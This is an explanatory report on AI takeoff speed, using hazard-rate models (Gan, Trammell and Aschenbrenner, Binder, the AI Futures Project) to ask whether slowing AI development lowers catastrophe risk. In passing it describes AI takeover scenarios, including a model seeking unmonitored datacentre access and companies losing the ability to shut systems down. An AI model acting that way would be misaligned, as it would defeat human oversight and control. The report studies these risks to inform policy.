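# Takeoff speed and the duration of AI catastrophe risk

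## What takeoff speed and hazard mean

In writing about artificial intelligence, takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. Guesses at how long it would take range from days to decades. The speed matters to people who expect AI to be dangerous because it affects when the danger arrives and how long it lasts. They mostly worry about an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Governments and companies would have to prepare in advance if all the danger fell within a single month, but may be able to prepare as they go if it stretched over ten years. To measure danger over time, writers have borrowed the hazard rate from survival analysis.

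### Takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom posed the classic version of the question in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*: once a machine has human-level general intelligence, how long is it until some machine is radically superintelligent? According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom divides the possible answers into fast takeoff (minutes to days), moderate takeoff (months or years) and slow takeoff (decades or centuries). He models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as "optimization power", the effort going into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. Takeoff is then fast unless recalcitrance rises steeply enough to hold down the growth rate.

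Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, measure takeoff from the first AI near human level to one that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. Bostrom would class takeoffs of eight months and three years as moderate, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the first fast and the second slow. The rest of this report uses "fast" and "slow" as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do, since their split is simpler.

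"Near human level" is vague, and recent forecasters prefer milestones that someone could in principle check. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, measures takeoff from Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding. In practice, an AI reaches this milestone if companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up using AI. The endpoint is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As an illustration, the essay assumes 1.5 years between these milestones when development runs at full speed, which doesn't fit neatly into either "months" or "years".

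A takeoff period means little unless we know which milestones mark its start and end. The same group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes superintelligence as a milestone, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Measuring to that point could give a longer takeoff for the same events than stopping at an earlier milestone. The length also depends on the starting milestone. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind. People who use the milder definition start measuring earlier, so they report a longer takeoff than someone who expects the same events but reserves the word "AGI" for a stronger system.

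### Start date, smoothness and the outside world

A timeline usually means a forecast of when takeoff begins, which is a different quantity from how long takeoff lasts. Human-level AI could arrive in 2027 and take twenty years to far surpass people, or arrive in 2060 and do so in a week. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, distinguishes the two. It counts the time until an Automated Coder or a superhuman AI researcher as timeline, and the time from the superhuman researcher to superintelligence and beyond as takeoff. Under this definition, part of what the AI Futures Project counts as takeoff happens before takeoff begins. The two quantities are probably correlated in practice, since, as Cotra points out, someone who expects a slow takeoff will usually also expect a later start. But a policy can affect one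 more than the other. The AI Futures Project expects that a slowdown beginning before Automated Coder would delay that milestone more than it would lengthen takeoff.

The speed of a takeoff is also separate from its smoothness. Takeoff is continuous if there are no large jumps in capability between one system and the next. Continuous progress can still be very quick. A hundred small improvements, one a day, would make a continuous takeoff that lasts little more than three months. In the fast takeoff that Cotra describes, the cognitive abilities of AI grow rapidly but smoothly throughout. A slow takeoff could also be discontinuous, with two great leaps in a decade of near-stagnation. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, has a chart of "slow continuous takeoff", where "slow" describes the speed and "continuous" the smoothness.

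Takeoff is most easily confused with change in the world outside the AI companies. Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by that outside change, because "AGI" and "superintelligence" are slippery words. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields then make in each calendar year? On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology barely changes, and then inventions that would have taken people centuries arrive in months, weeks or days. People outside the industry would notice little until late. On the slow view, AI can't speed up its own improvement that much until machines also do the physical work of making AI, so factories and laboratories visibly change first, and the whole process takes years.

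Surveys show how far apart the dates for AI capability and its economic effects can be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, separates forecasts of technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the machines, was 2116. Differences in wording can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, but that leaves most of the 69-year gap unexplained. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition accepts either far-superhuman AI or a world in which AI does almost all productive work as the endpoint. For loss of control, AI capability seems the better measure, because control could fail while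 the economy still looked ordinary. The outside world also matters, since Cotra argues that whether a hostile AI could wipe people out depends on what it could actually build.

### The hazard rate

A hazard rate is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given month, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries use the same quantity for human deaths, where it rises with age. Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017) applies it to the human species.

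Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. On a graph of the hazard rate against time, H is the area under the curve. The economic paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), *Existential Risk and Growth*, calls this area "cumulative risk", but H is not itself a probability and can exceed 1. To turn it into one, cut the period into short slices. The chance of getting through a single slice is 1 minus the hazard in that slice, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of those terms. As the slices shrink, the product approaches e^(−H), so the probability of catastrophe is

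P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 and P = 1 − e^(−0.12) = 0.113, or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the world has survived the earlier months. The difference is much bigger at higher hazard rates. At 10 percent a month for a year, H is 1.2 and the probability is about 70 percent, whereas adding the monthly rates would give an impossible 120 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if the hazard rate stays above some fixed positive level forever, however low, H grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain.

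The AI Futures Project uses a monthly figure of this kind in a proposal for regulation. In its example, outside assessors put the chance of irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff, and at around 40 percent under a regime that limits the risk each company may run. The project then arrives at roughly 1 percent a month, assuming three leading companies. One way to reproduce that number is to convert the 40 percent into H, which gives 0.51, and then divide by eighteen months and by three companies, which gives just under 0.01. So the 1 percent applies to each company, and the world would face nearly 3 percent a month. The numbers are illustrative, and the project says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of making AI safe.

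A hazard rate requires an event with a date, and loss of control may not have an obvious one. The AI Futures Project expects a takeover to involve many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. An early marker of takeover would be when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own datacentre, and a late one would be the death of more than a billion people. The project leans towards early markers because governments may have lost the power to intervene long before the late ones. Choosing a later marker shifts the whole hazard curve to the right, even though the events themselves are the same.

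These hazard rates are degrees of belief, not measurements, and they change with the evidence. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be harmless, with no hazard, or dangerous, with a hazard of 2 percent a month. The overall rate starts at 1 percent a month, but each month without a catastrophe is some evidence that the AI is harmless, so the rate falls even though the AI hasn't changed. The probability of catastrophe within ten years is 45 percent in this example, compared with 70 percent if the rate stayed at 1 percent a month. A reader's comment under Sandberg's post makes the same point about populations in which only some members are vulnerable to a disease.

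### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risk from step risk. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. A step risk, which Ord and others call a transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* credits the book with the distinction but notes that Nick Beckstead mentioned it earlier, in 2013.

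An asteroid strike is the standard example of a state risk. The chance that an asteroid of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is larger than the chance that one does so by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites Ord's estimate of about one in a million per century for an asteroid that ends civilisation or the species. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an upper limit of one in 870,000 per year for all natural causes of extinction together. Even at that limit, H would take more than 100,000 years to reach 0.12, the value it reaches in one year at a hazard of 1 percent a month.

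A step risk is like the risk of surgery. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without treatment, the patient runs a small risk of dying every day, which accumulates. The operation carries a much larger risk all at once, but a patient who survives it faces a lower daily risk afterwards. Plotted as hazard over time, the disease is a long, low curve and the operation is a spike. Sandberg calls a transition risk "an impulse of hazard". An operation that kills 11 percent of patients adds 0.12 to H at once, as much as a year at 1 percent a month. On a logarithmic scale, the chance of survival slopes steadily downwards under a constant state risk and drops straight down at a step risk.

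The EA Forum entry treats AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk, and McAleese likewise pictures the first superintelligence as a single spike in risk. Bostrom acknowledges that this is a simplification, since there may be no specific moment of launch, only a series of advances and deployments. A takeoff probably contains both state and step hazard. State hazard is the danger from having AI systems of a given capability in the world, and step hazard is the danger from moving to more capable ones. The AI Futures Project's list of emergencies that a company should plan for includes one of each. A model that tries to gain unmonitored access to its company's datacentre is a state hazard, because it could do so in any month the company runs it. A training run that yields a more capable model than anyone expected is a step hazard. The mix matters a great deal because a change in takeoff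 speed affects the two kinds of hazard differently.

### Concentrated and spread-out risk

Risk is concentrated if most of the cumulative hazard, H, falls in one short stretch, and spread out if it is distributed over years. A simple measure is the share of H that falls in the worst three months. This measure uses H because hazards can be added across periods, unlike probabilities. The three-month window is arbitrary, but it is shorter than legislation or a research programme usually takes.

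Here are two invented risk curves, each with a constant hazard rate for as long as the danger lasts.

| | Short danger | Long danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | 3 months | 60 months |
| Hazard rate per month | 4% | 0.2% |
| Cumulative hazard (H) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 11% | 11% |
| Share of H in the worst three months | 100% | 5% |

One danger lasts twenty times as long as the other, but the chance of surviving each is the same. If the long danger rises to 1 percent a month, H becomes 0.6 and the probability of catastrophe becomes 45 percent. The long danger is then far worse overall, even though its monthly risk is still lower than that of the short one. If instead the long danger stays as it was and the short one falls to 0.4 percent a month, the short one's total risk drops to about 1 percent. Neither adjustment changes the durations or the shares in the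 bottom row, so the size of a danger cannot be inferred from its duration alone.

The length of a takeoff also does not determine how concentrated its risk is. A five-year takeoff could carry a hazard of 3.6 percent a month for one quarter and about 0.02 percent in each of the other 57 months. H would again be 0.12, with 90 percent of it in those three months. The AI Futures Project suspects that real takeoffs tend to follow this pattern, with less risk in the early stages than in the later ones, so it would set its monthly ceiling above the average. The risk from a three-month takeoff could also be spread over years if the systems it produced remained dangerous for that long.

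## How a change of speed redistributes the danger

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" AI development, according to the AI Futures Project. Pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of the most capable AI without necessarily stopping it. A slower takeoff spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which could raise or lower the total danger. People would spend longer alongside AI they don't fully understand, but they would also have longer to learn how to make its successors safe. The economist Li Gan weighs these two effects using a mathematical model of takeoff in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

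### Slowing down without learning anything

Gan measures capability with an index, F, which is 0 at Automated Coder and 1 at Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Takeoff speed, f, is the increase in F per month. State hazard, h, is measured per month, and step hazard, k, per unit of capability gained. Before counting any protection from safety research, the hazard rate is h + k × f.

Suppose AI is about to cross a tenth of the index, with h = 0.02 and k = 1. At a speed of 0.1 a month, the crossing takes one month and the hazard rate is 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12. Halving the speed makes each month safer, because the hazard rate falls to 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, but it makes the whole crossing more dangerous, because the crossing takes two months and the cumulative hazard rises from 0.12 to 0.14. The step hazard totals 0.1 at either speed because the gain in capability is the same, while the state hazard doubles from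 0.02 to 0.04.

Adding up such crossings over the whole index gives

H = ∫₀¹ [h(F)/f(F) + k(F)] dF.

Both hazards may vary with capability, so they are written h(F) and k(F). Since f is capability per month, 1/f is months per unit of capability, and h/f is the state hazard that builds up while capability rises by one unit. Slowing down raises h/f and does not change k. So if nobody learns anything about safety, a takeoff that is slower at every level of capability is more dangerous, unless there is no state hazard. In Gan's numerical scenario, cutting capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of a company's computing power lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this slowdown raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

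### Adding safety knowledge

Slowing down can lower the total only if people use the time to learn. Gan represents safety knowledge as a stock, S, which starts at zero and grows with research into aligning, understanding and testing AI. Knowledge multiplies both kinds of hazard by e^(−S), so the full formula is

H = ∫₀¹ [h(F)/f(F) + k(F)] · e^(−S) dF.

The bracket is the hazard of crossing a unit of capability at level F if people had no safety knowledge. The factor e^(−S) is the fraction of that hazard that remains, given what people know by the time AI reaches F. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. The integral adds up the remaining hazard from the first milestone to the last, and 1 − e^(−H) converts the sum into a probability.

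A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), makes the separate assumption that S grows at a constant rate of learning σ, so that S = σt, where t is the date at which AI reaches level F. An extra month then multiplies all the hazard still ahead by e^(−σ), a cut of nearly 8 percent if σ is 0.08, but it also adds a month of state hazard at the current level of capability.

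Learning doesn't guarantee that the first effect is the larger one. Gan points out that if state hazard is the same at every level of capability and there is no step hazard, slowing down still adds risk. The danger in any month then depends only on how much people have learned by that point. The tenth month is equally dangerous whether AI has covered a third of the index or nearly all of it, and a slower takeoff has more months. Delay can help only if some danger, such as step hazard or the extra state hazard of more capable AI, is postponed until people know more.

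It also matters that S grows with calendar time. Suppose researchers learned a fixed amount from each new model in the first week and nothing from studying it for longer. S would then depend on F alone, so at any given level of capability people would know the same amount however long AI took to get there. The factor e^(−S) would shrink h and k by amounts that don't depend on speed, and slowing down would again add state hazard for no benefit. Real safety research probably lies between these extremes, since some of it needs access to the latest model and some only needs time.

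### A worked example at constant speed

The next example is this reference's own, with invented numbers. AI crosses the whole index at a constant speed over T months, so f = 1/T. State hazard is h per month throughout, the total step hazard is k, knowledge is σt, and the danger ends at T. The hazard rate at time t is then (h + k/T) · e^(−σt), and adding it up from 0 to T gives

H = (hT + k)(1 − e^(−σT)) / (σT).

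The first factor, hT + k, is what H would be with no learning. The rest of the expression is the average fraction of hazard that remains after learning, which is close to 1 for a very short takeoff and falls towards zero as T grows. The table sets k at 1 and uses three combinations of the other two quantities.

| Takeoff period | H with no learning (h = 0.02) | H with learning (h = 0.02, σ = 0.08) | H with learning (h = 0.06, σ = 0.08) |
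| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 months | 1.24 | 0.80 | 1.11 |
| 36 months | 1.72 | 0.56 | 1.04 |
| 60 months | 2.20 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

An instant takeoff has only step hazard, so H is 1.00 in every column and the probability of catastrophe is 63 percent. In the middle column, stretching the takeoff to three years lowers the probability to 43 percent. The last column differs only in having three times the state hazard, but there slowing down at first increases the risk. H peaks at about 1.11 near 14 months and returns to 1.00 at about 45 months.

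Two thresholds for h explain the difference. When T is small, H is approximately k + (h − kσ/2)T, so a small slowdown from an instant takeoff helps only if h is below kσ/2, which is 0.04 here. The factor of a half arises because the steps are spread evenly through the takeoff, so adding a month to the takeoff delays the average step by only half a month but adds a full month of state hazard. When T is very large, H approaches h/σ, so a long enough takeoff is safer than an instant one only if h is below kσ, or 0.08. At an h of 0.06, which is between the thresholds, a short delay increases the risk but a very long one reduces it. If h were above 0.08, no constant-speed takeoff of any length would be as safe as an instant one.

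These thresholds assume that takeoff would otherwise be instant, which is not certain. If takeoff would last 18 months anyway, it is already past the peak in the last column, and stretching it to 30 months lowers H from 1.10 to 1.06. So the same policy could be harmful if takeoff would otherwise take a week, and mildly useful if it would otherwise take a year and a half.

Neither threshold depends on the overall level of danger. Doubling both h and k doubles H for every length of takeoff, so it doesn't change which of two lengths is safer. Two people who put the risk at 5 percent and 60 percent could therefore agree about whether slowing down helps, provided they agree about the ratio of state to step hazard and the rate of learning. People who agree that AI is extremely dangerous could still disagree about which speed is safer if they differ on that ratio or rate.

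Slowing down also makes the risk less concentrated. In this example, the riskiest three months are always the first three, because the hazard rate falls steadily as people learn. They account for 35 percent of H in a 12-month takeoff and 23 percent in a 36-month one. In real takeoffs, the riskiest months would more likely come late, since more capable AI is presumably more dangerous.

A long takeoff looks much better if state hazard rises with capability. Suppose state hazard climbs steadily from zero to 0.12 a month, so that its average over the index is still 0.06. H now peaks at about 1.06 for a takeoff of six to seven months, and falls back to 1.00 at around 15 months instead of 45. For a 36-month takeoff, H is 0.74, down from 1.04 with constant state hazard. In a slow takeoff, people spend the extra months with weak AI while they still know little, and they know much more by the time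 they face dangerous systems.

### Gan's calibrated scenario

Gan assigns numbers to a more realistic version in which both capability and danger accelerate. Several come from the AI Futures Project illustration discussed above, and Gan supplies the rest. Nobody has measured the quantities that matter most, so the scenario shows what a set of opinions implies.

| Input | Value | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
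| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Probability if regulators cap each company's risk | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Research speed at the last milestone compared with the first, for the same computing power | 10 times | Gan's assumption |
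| Share of H in the upper half of the capability index | Three quarters | Gan's assumption |
| Split of hazard at full speed | Half state, half step | Gan's assumption |
| Effect of a month's safety research | Removes 8.3% of all later hazard | Fitted to the 40% figure |

In this scenario, capability rises slowly for a year and then quickly. Computing power grows eightfold over the 18 months, but Gan assumes that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so research becomes about 2.8 times as fast. The AI's own contribution multiplies that speed by ten, for a total of about 28. As a result, AI takes 15 months to reach the middle of the index and covers the other half in the last three.

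The hazard is even more lopsided. It starts at 0.0047 a month and has reached 1.20 by the time takeoff is complete. If it stayed constant at the later rate, the chance of catastrophe within a single month would be 70 percent. About three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the final three months. The risk in a takeoff of a year and a half is thus very concentrated, even though neither Bostrom nor Cotton-Barratt and Ord would place that length at the extreme fast end.

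That concentration follows mostly from the model's assumptions. Gan assumes that each unit of capability is more dangerous to cross than the last, with the danger rising steadily by a factor of nine over the whole index. This puts three quarters of the hazard in the upper half. Accelerating research then compresses the upper half into three months. If every unit of capability were equally dangerous, the acceleration alone would still put half of the hazard in those months. The claim that risk comes late is therefore reasonably robust within the model, but the figure of three quarters depends on the assumed ninefold increase.

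The learning rate has weaker support than its two significant figures suggest. Gan converts the fall from 75 to 40 percent under regulation into a monthly amount of learning by treating regulation as a 12-month pause at the very start, during which computing power also stops growing. To reach 40 percent, a year's learning must cut the hazard of the later takeoff from 1.386 to 0.493. The year of waiting itself adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, and 1 − e^(−0.511) is 40 percent. This requires a σ of 0.086 a month. If regulation worked in some other way, for instance by making companies abandon their riskiest models, the 40 percent figure would be much weaker evidence of how fast people learn.

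With these inputs, slowing down greatly reduces the risk. Gan calculates the risk for different shares of computing power devoted to capability research, holding safety research at 5 percent. At a 95 percent share, the takeoff shortens to 14.6 months and the probability of catastrophe is 81 percent. At 7.7 percent, it lengthens to 30 months and the probability drops to 47 percent. The same slowdown adds 5.4 percentage points when researchers learn nothing from their work, but here it removes 28. Near full speed, one more month lowers H by about 0.08 and the probability by about two percentage points.

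The benefit is larger than in the constant-speed example because Gan's hazard comes mostly at the end, when a delay has given learning the most time to work. The scenario also assumes that knowledge gained from early models protects people equally well from later ones. That seems optimistic, since methods for controlling a system weaker than its overseers may fail on a stronger one. A third favourable assumption is that the danger stops when the takeoff is complete.

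Gan also reruns the main results for a takeoff that lasts 36 months at full speed, and nearly all the comparisons between policies keep their direction. This version doesn't test whether longer takeoffs are safer, because Gan again sets the full-speed risk at 75 percent and refits the other quantities around it. A takeoff may be long because research is hard or because people slow it down, and only the second is a change of speed in the sense used here.

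Others would start from much less than 75 percent. Gan cites a 25 percent estimate for AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. As in the worked example, lowering h and k by the same proportion would shrink all the risks but would not make a faster takeoff safer than a slower one.

### When faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that faster technological progress typically lowers the long-run risk of catastrophe or leaves it unchanged. Their model covers technology in general, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and follows it into the indefinite future. In its simplest form the hazard rate depends only on the current level of technology, A. The cumulative hazard is then

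H = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

where δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A, and dA/dt is the speed of progress. This is the formula for a takeoff with state hazard and no learning. Going faster means spending less time at each level, so H goes down.

A temporary burst of progress lowers the total risk only if the cumulative hazard, H, is finite. If advanced technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain with or without the burst. If technology does eventually become safe, the burst makes it safe sooner. Stopping progress for good is the worst policy in this model, because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining that the world is repeatedly reset to 1924. The hazard rate might well have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century each time, and enough repetitions would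 presumably end in disaster.

Acceleration can lower the total risk of catastrophe while making the near future more dangerous. If the hazard rate is currently rising with technology, faster progress makes it rise sooner, which increases the danger to people alive at the time. In slides on the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow down, even where concern for the long term is a reason to speed up. Two people who agree on the hazard curve could want different speeds if one cares mainly about the next twenty years and the other cares about the next million.

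The simple model gives no reason to expect that technology will ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. While people are poor, an extra unit of consumption is worth a lot to them, so they accept dangerous technologies as they arrive. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the similar curve some economists draw for pollution.

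Survival isn't guaranteed even with an ideal government, because it depends on two conditions. First, it must be possible to reduce the hazard by holding consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety. Second, as people get richer, the value of extra consumption must fall faster than it would if each doubling of consumption brought the same gain in wellbeing. Otherwise, a government that weighs consumption against safety never does quite enough, and H is infinite. Where H is finite, faster growth also helps by making the future more valuable, which gives the government a reason to be more careful today.

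The paper's own simulation shows a modest effect. It starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate reaches about 0.1 percent a year at present, rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines, leaving humanity a 65 percent chance of surviving for good. A sudden jump in technology equivalent to ten years' growth raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten moderately dangerous years. The hazard in Gan's takeoff model is much higher, starting at nearly 0.5 percent a month and ending far above that.

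Trammell and Aschenbrenner disagree with Gan about speed because they make different assumptions about what makes people safer. In the simple version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, safety comes with technology, so getting there sooner adds no risk. In Gan's model, safety takes months of research, and a company that rushes reaches dangerous AI before the research is done. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which speed increases the risk, because safety improves on a fixed schedule. The hazard rate in this example is technology multiplied by a safety factor of 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, H is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, H is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The safety factor plays the same role as e^(−S) when S depends on calendar time.

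The effect of AI takeoff speed on risk depends crucially on whether safety work speeds up along with capability work. If AI that does ten years of capability research in one year also does ten years of safety research in that year, slowing down has little benefit and prolongs the state hazard. If some of the work runs at a human pace, such as experiments that take a fixed time or the decisions of regulators, Gan's version fits better. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result requires a balanced acceleration, in which dangerous and protective technologies all arrive sooner. They note that speeding up only some of them could have a different effect. An AI takeoff driven by automated coding doesn't look balanced, at least in its early stages.

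The policy assumption also seems strained over such a short period. In the model, the government adjusts its safety policy immediately and correctly to each new level of technology. That may be a tolerable simplification for a century of growth, but in Gan's scenario policy would have to keep up with a hazard rate that multiplies many times over within months. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a bad enough policy failure could overturn their result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that actual spending on these risks is far below the ideal. They also stress that the result is no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since strict regulation makes the later years safe.

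### When the pace itself is dangerous

Gan assumes the total step hazard is the same at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, more generally, let the hazard rate be proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. The total hazard from crossing a given range of technology is then proportional to the speed raised to ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total, as in Gan's model. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard rate and halves the time, so the total doubles. This could happen if several untested systems released together interacted in ways that nobody had time to notice. If ζ is below 1, higher speed lowers the total, and running risky experiments at the same time is safer than running them one after another.

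A value of ζ above 1 would be a strong argument against a fast takeoff, even without learning. In the constant-speed example, the step hazard would grow without limit as the takeoff period approached zero. An instant takeoff would then be the worst option instead of the benchmark that slower takeoffs must improve on. No source estimates ζ for AI.

Government policy could offset some of this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once a society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). β measures how strongly those sacrifices reduce the hazard, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The simulation sets β to 2 and γ to 1.5, so the limit is 5. Before any sacrifices begin, the limit is 1. The higher limit depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as monitoring waste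 water for new diseases. It would be too high for precautions that each laboratory has to buy separately.

A later version of the paper, from December 2025, is more qualified. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises the danger of transitions if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Total risk may then be lowest at some finite speed. That speed is still above zero whenever there is any state risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner add in the abstract that it "may easily be high". For AI, this would rule out permanent stagnation as the safest course, but it would not show that the present speed is below the safest one.

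### How long to wait before deploying

Some of the danger that builds up during a delay may come from sources other than AI. Damon Binder's model of AI deployment, which Gan cites as an earlier form of the condition for delay to be worthwhile, concerns a single decision about when to switch on a superintelligent system. In the model, an aligned system protects humanity from every other threat, and a misaligned one causes human extinction. Until the system is switched on, humanity faces a yearly extinction risk, r, from causes such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. The chance of success is the probability of surviving until deployment multiplied by P, the probability that the system is aligned.

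Waiting a little longer reduces the first probability at the rate r, the annual background risk, and raises the second, P, if safety research is making progress. Waiting is worthwhile when P's proportional growth per year exceeds r. Suppose P would rise from 80 to 82 percent over the next year. That is a proportional gain of 2.5 percent, so waiting is worthwhile unless the background risk is higher than 2.5 percent a year. If P would rise only from 99 to 99.05 percent, a background risk of 0.1 percent a year is enough to make waiting a mistake.

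If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the risk of deployment falls by a tenth each year, the best time to deploy is when the deployment risk reaches about 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, this would take nearly thirty years, far longer than the delay in most proposals for slowing AI. Even so, waiting for perfect safety is never right in this model if the background risk stays above some positive level, because that risk would eventually kill everyone. This result depends heavily on safety improving steadily. If the deployment risk stopped falling at 5 percent, there would be no reason to wait further.

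The condition only compares deploying now with deploying slightly later. A long delay can be worthwhile even when a short one isn't, for instance if a major safety advance is several years away. In the worked example, H similarly rises before it falls when h = 0.06.

During a takeoff, dangerous AI already exists, so waiting exposes people to its state hazard as well as the background risk. But waiting also reduces the hazard still ahead, which falls at the rate σ as people learn. Ignoring other threats, an extra month lowers the total risk if σ times the hazard ahead is greater than the current state hazard. When the extra time comes can matter as much as how long it lasts. In the constant-speed example, a short wait at the start, after which AI makes the whole gain at once, lowers the total risk if h is below kσ. That is twice the limit for a short, evenly spread takeoff, because waiting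 first delays every step by the full amount.

In Binder's model, different people can also have different stopping points. A government that fears its own destruction will count that as background risk, even if humanity would survive. If it puts the chance at 1 percent a year, it will deploy once the risk from AI falls to about 9 percent, while humanity as a whole would do better to wait for 1 percent. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12 to 8 percent would lead this government to deploy immediately. If the technique had stayed secret, the government might have kept waiting while the risk continued to fall.

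## How long takeoff is expected to last

Whether slowing AI down makes it safer depends partly on how long takeoff would last without a slowdown. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasters estimate its length from how much AI speeds up AI research, how fast that research gets harder, how much computing power it needs, and how long it takes to test and use inventions in the physical world. Evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research improved a lot in the autumn of 2026, when outside researchers examined the pace of progress inside Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies.

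### The feedback loop

If AI does AI research, each improvement in AI helps produce the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort yields more capable AI. Progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computer chips only if the three steps together are strong enough to make each round quicker than the last.

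The AI Futures Project expresses the strength of the loop as a ratio, b, which is the time AI takes to double its boost to research divided by the time the previous doubling took. The ratio counts only improvements in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, because faster coding helps less and less once experiments must wait for computing power. Suppose a takeoff requires five doublings and the first takes six months. All five take 17 months if b is 0.7, 30 months if b is 1, and 45 months if b is 1.2.

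In the project's earlier model, built for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, b was about 0.7. In the median case of the December 2025 model, b is 1.2, so research taste alone would not keep progress accelerating. But the doublings get faster in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as sharply as in the earlier model. Takeoffs in the new model are also quicker than b alone implies, because companies keep adding chips.

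Diminishing returns raise b. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and each later one takes more work. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a faster pace also uses up the easy ideas faster. AI therefore has to contribute more and more labour just to keep research at its new speed.

### Computing power

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple version, labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate at which algorithms improve is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. A hundred times as much labour on the same chips would make algorithms improve only ten times as fast. AI labour could quickly grow that much, since a company can run more copies of a model or better ones, but adding chips requires factories and electricity.

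Some economists expect a much tighter limit, where extra labour soon adds almost nothing. Davidson thinks recent evidence rules out the strictest version, since AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. But the limit could still apply later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Some algorithms may also emerge only in larger training runs, in which case even very clever researchers would have to wait for the hardware. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable".

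In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, going from fully automated AI research to superintelligence takes months. In others, the intelligence explosion stalls, and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

### Physical experiments and adoption

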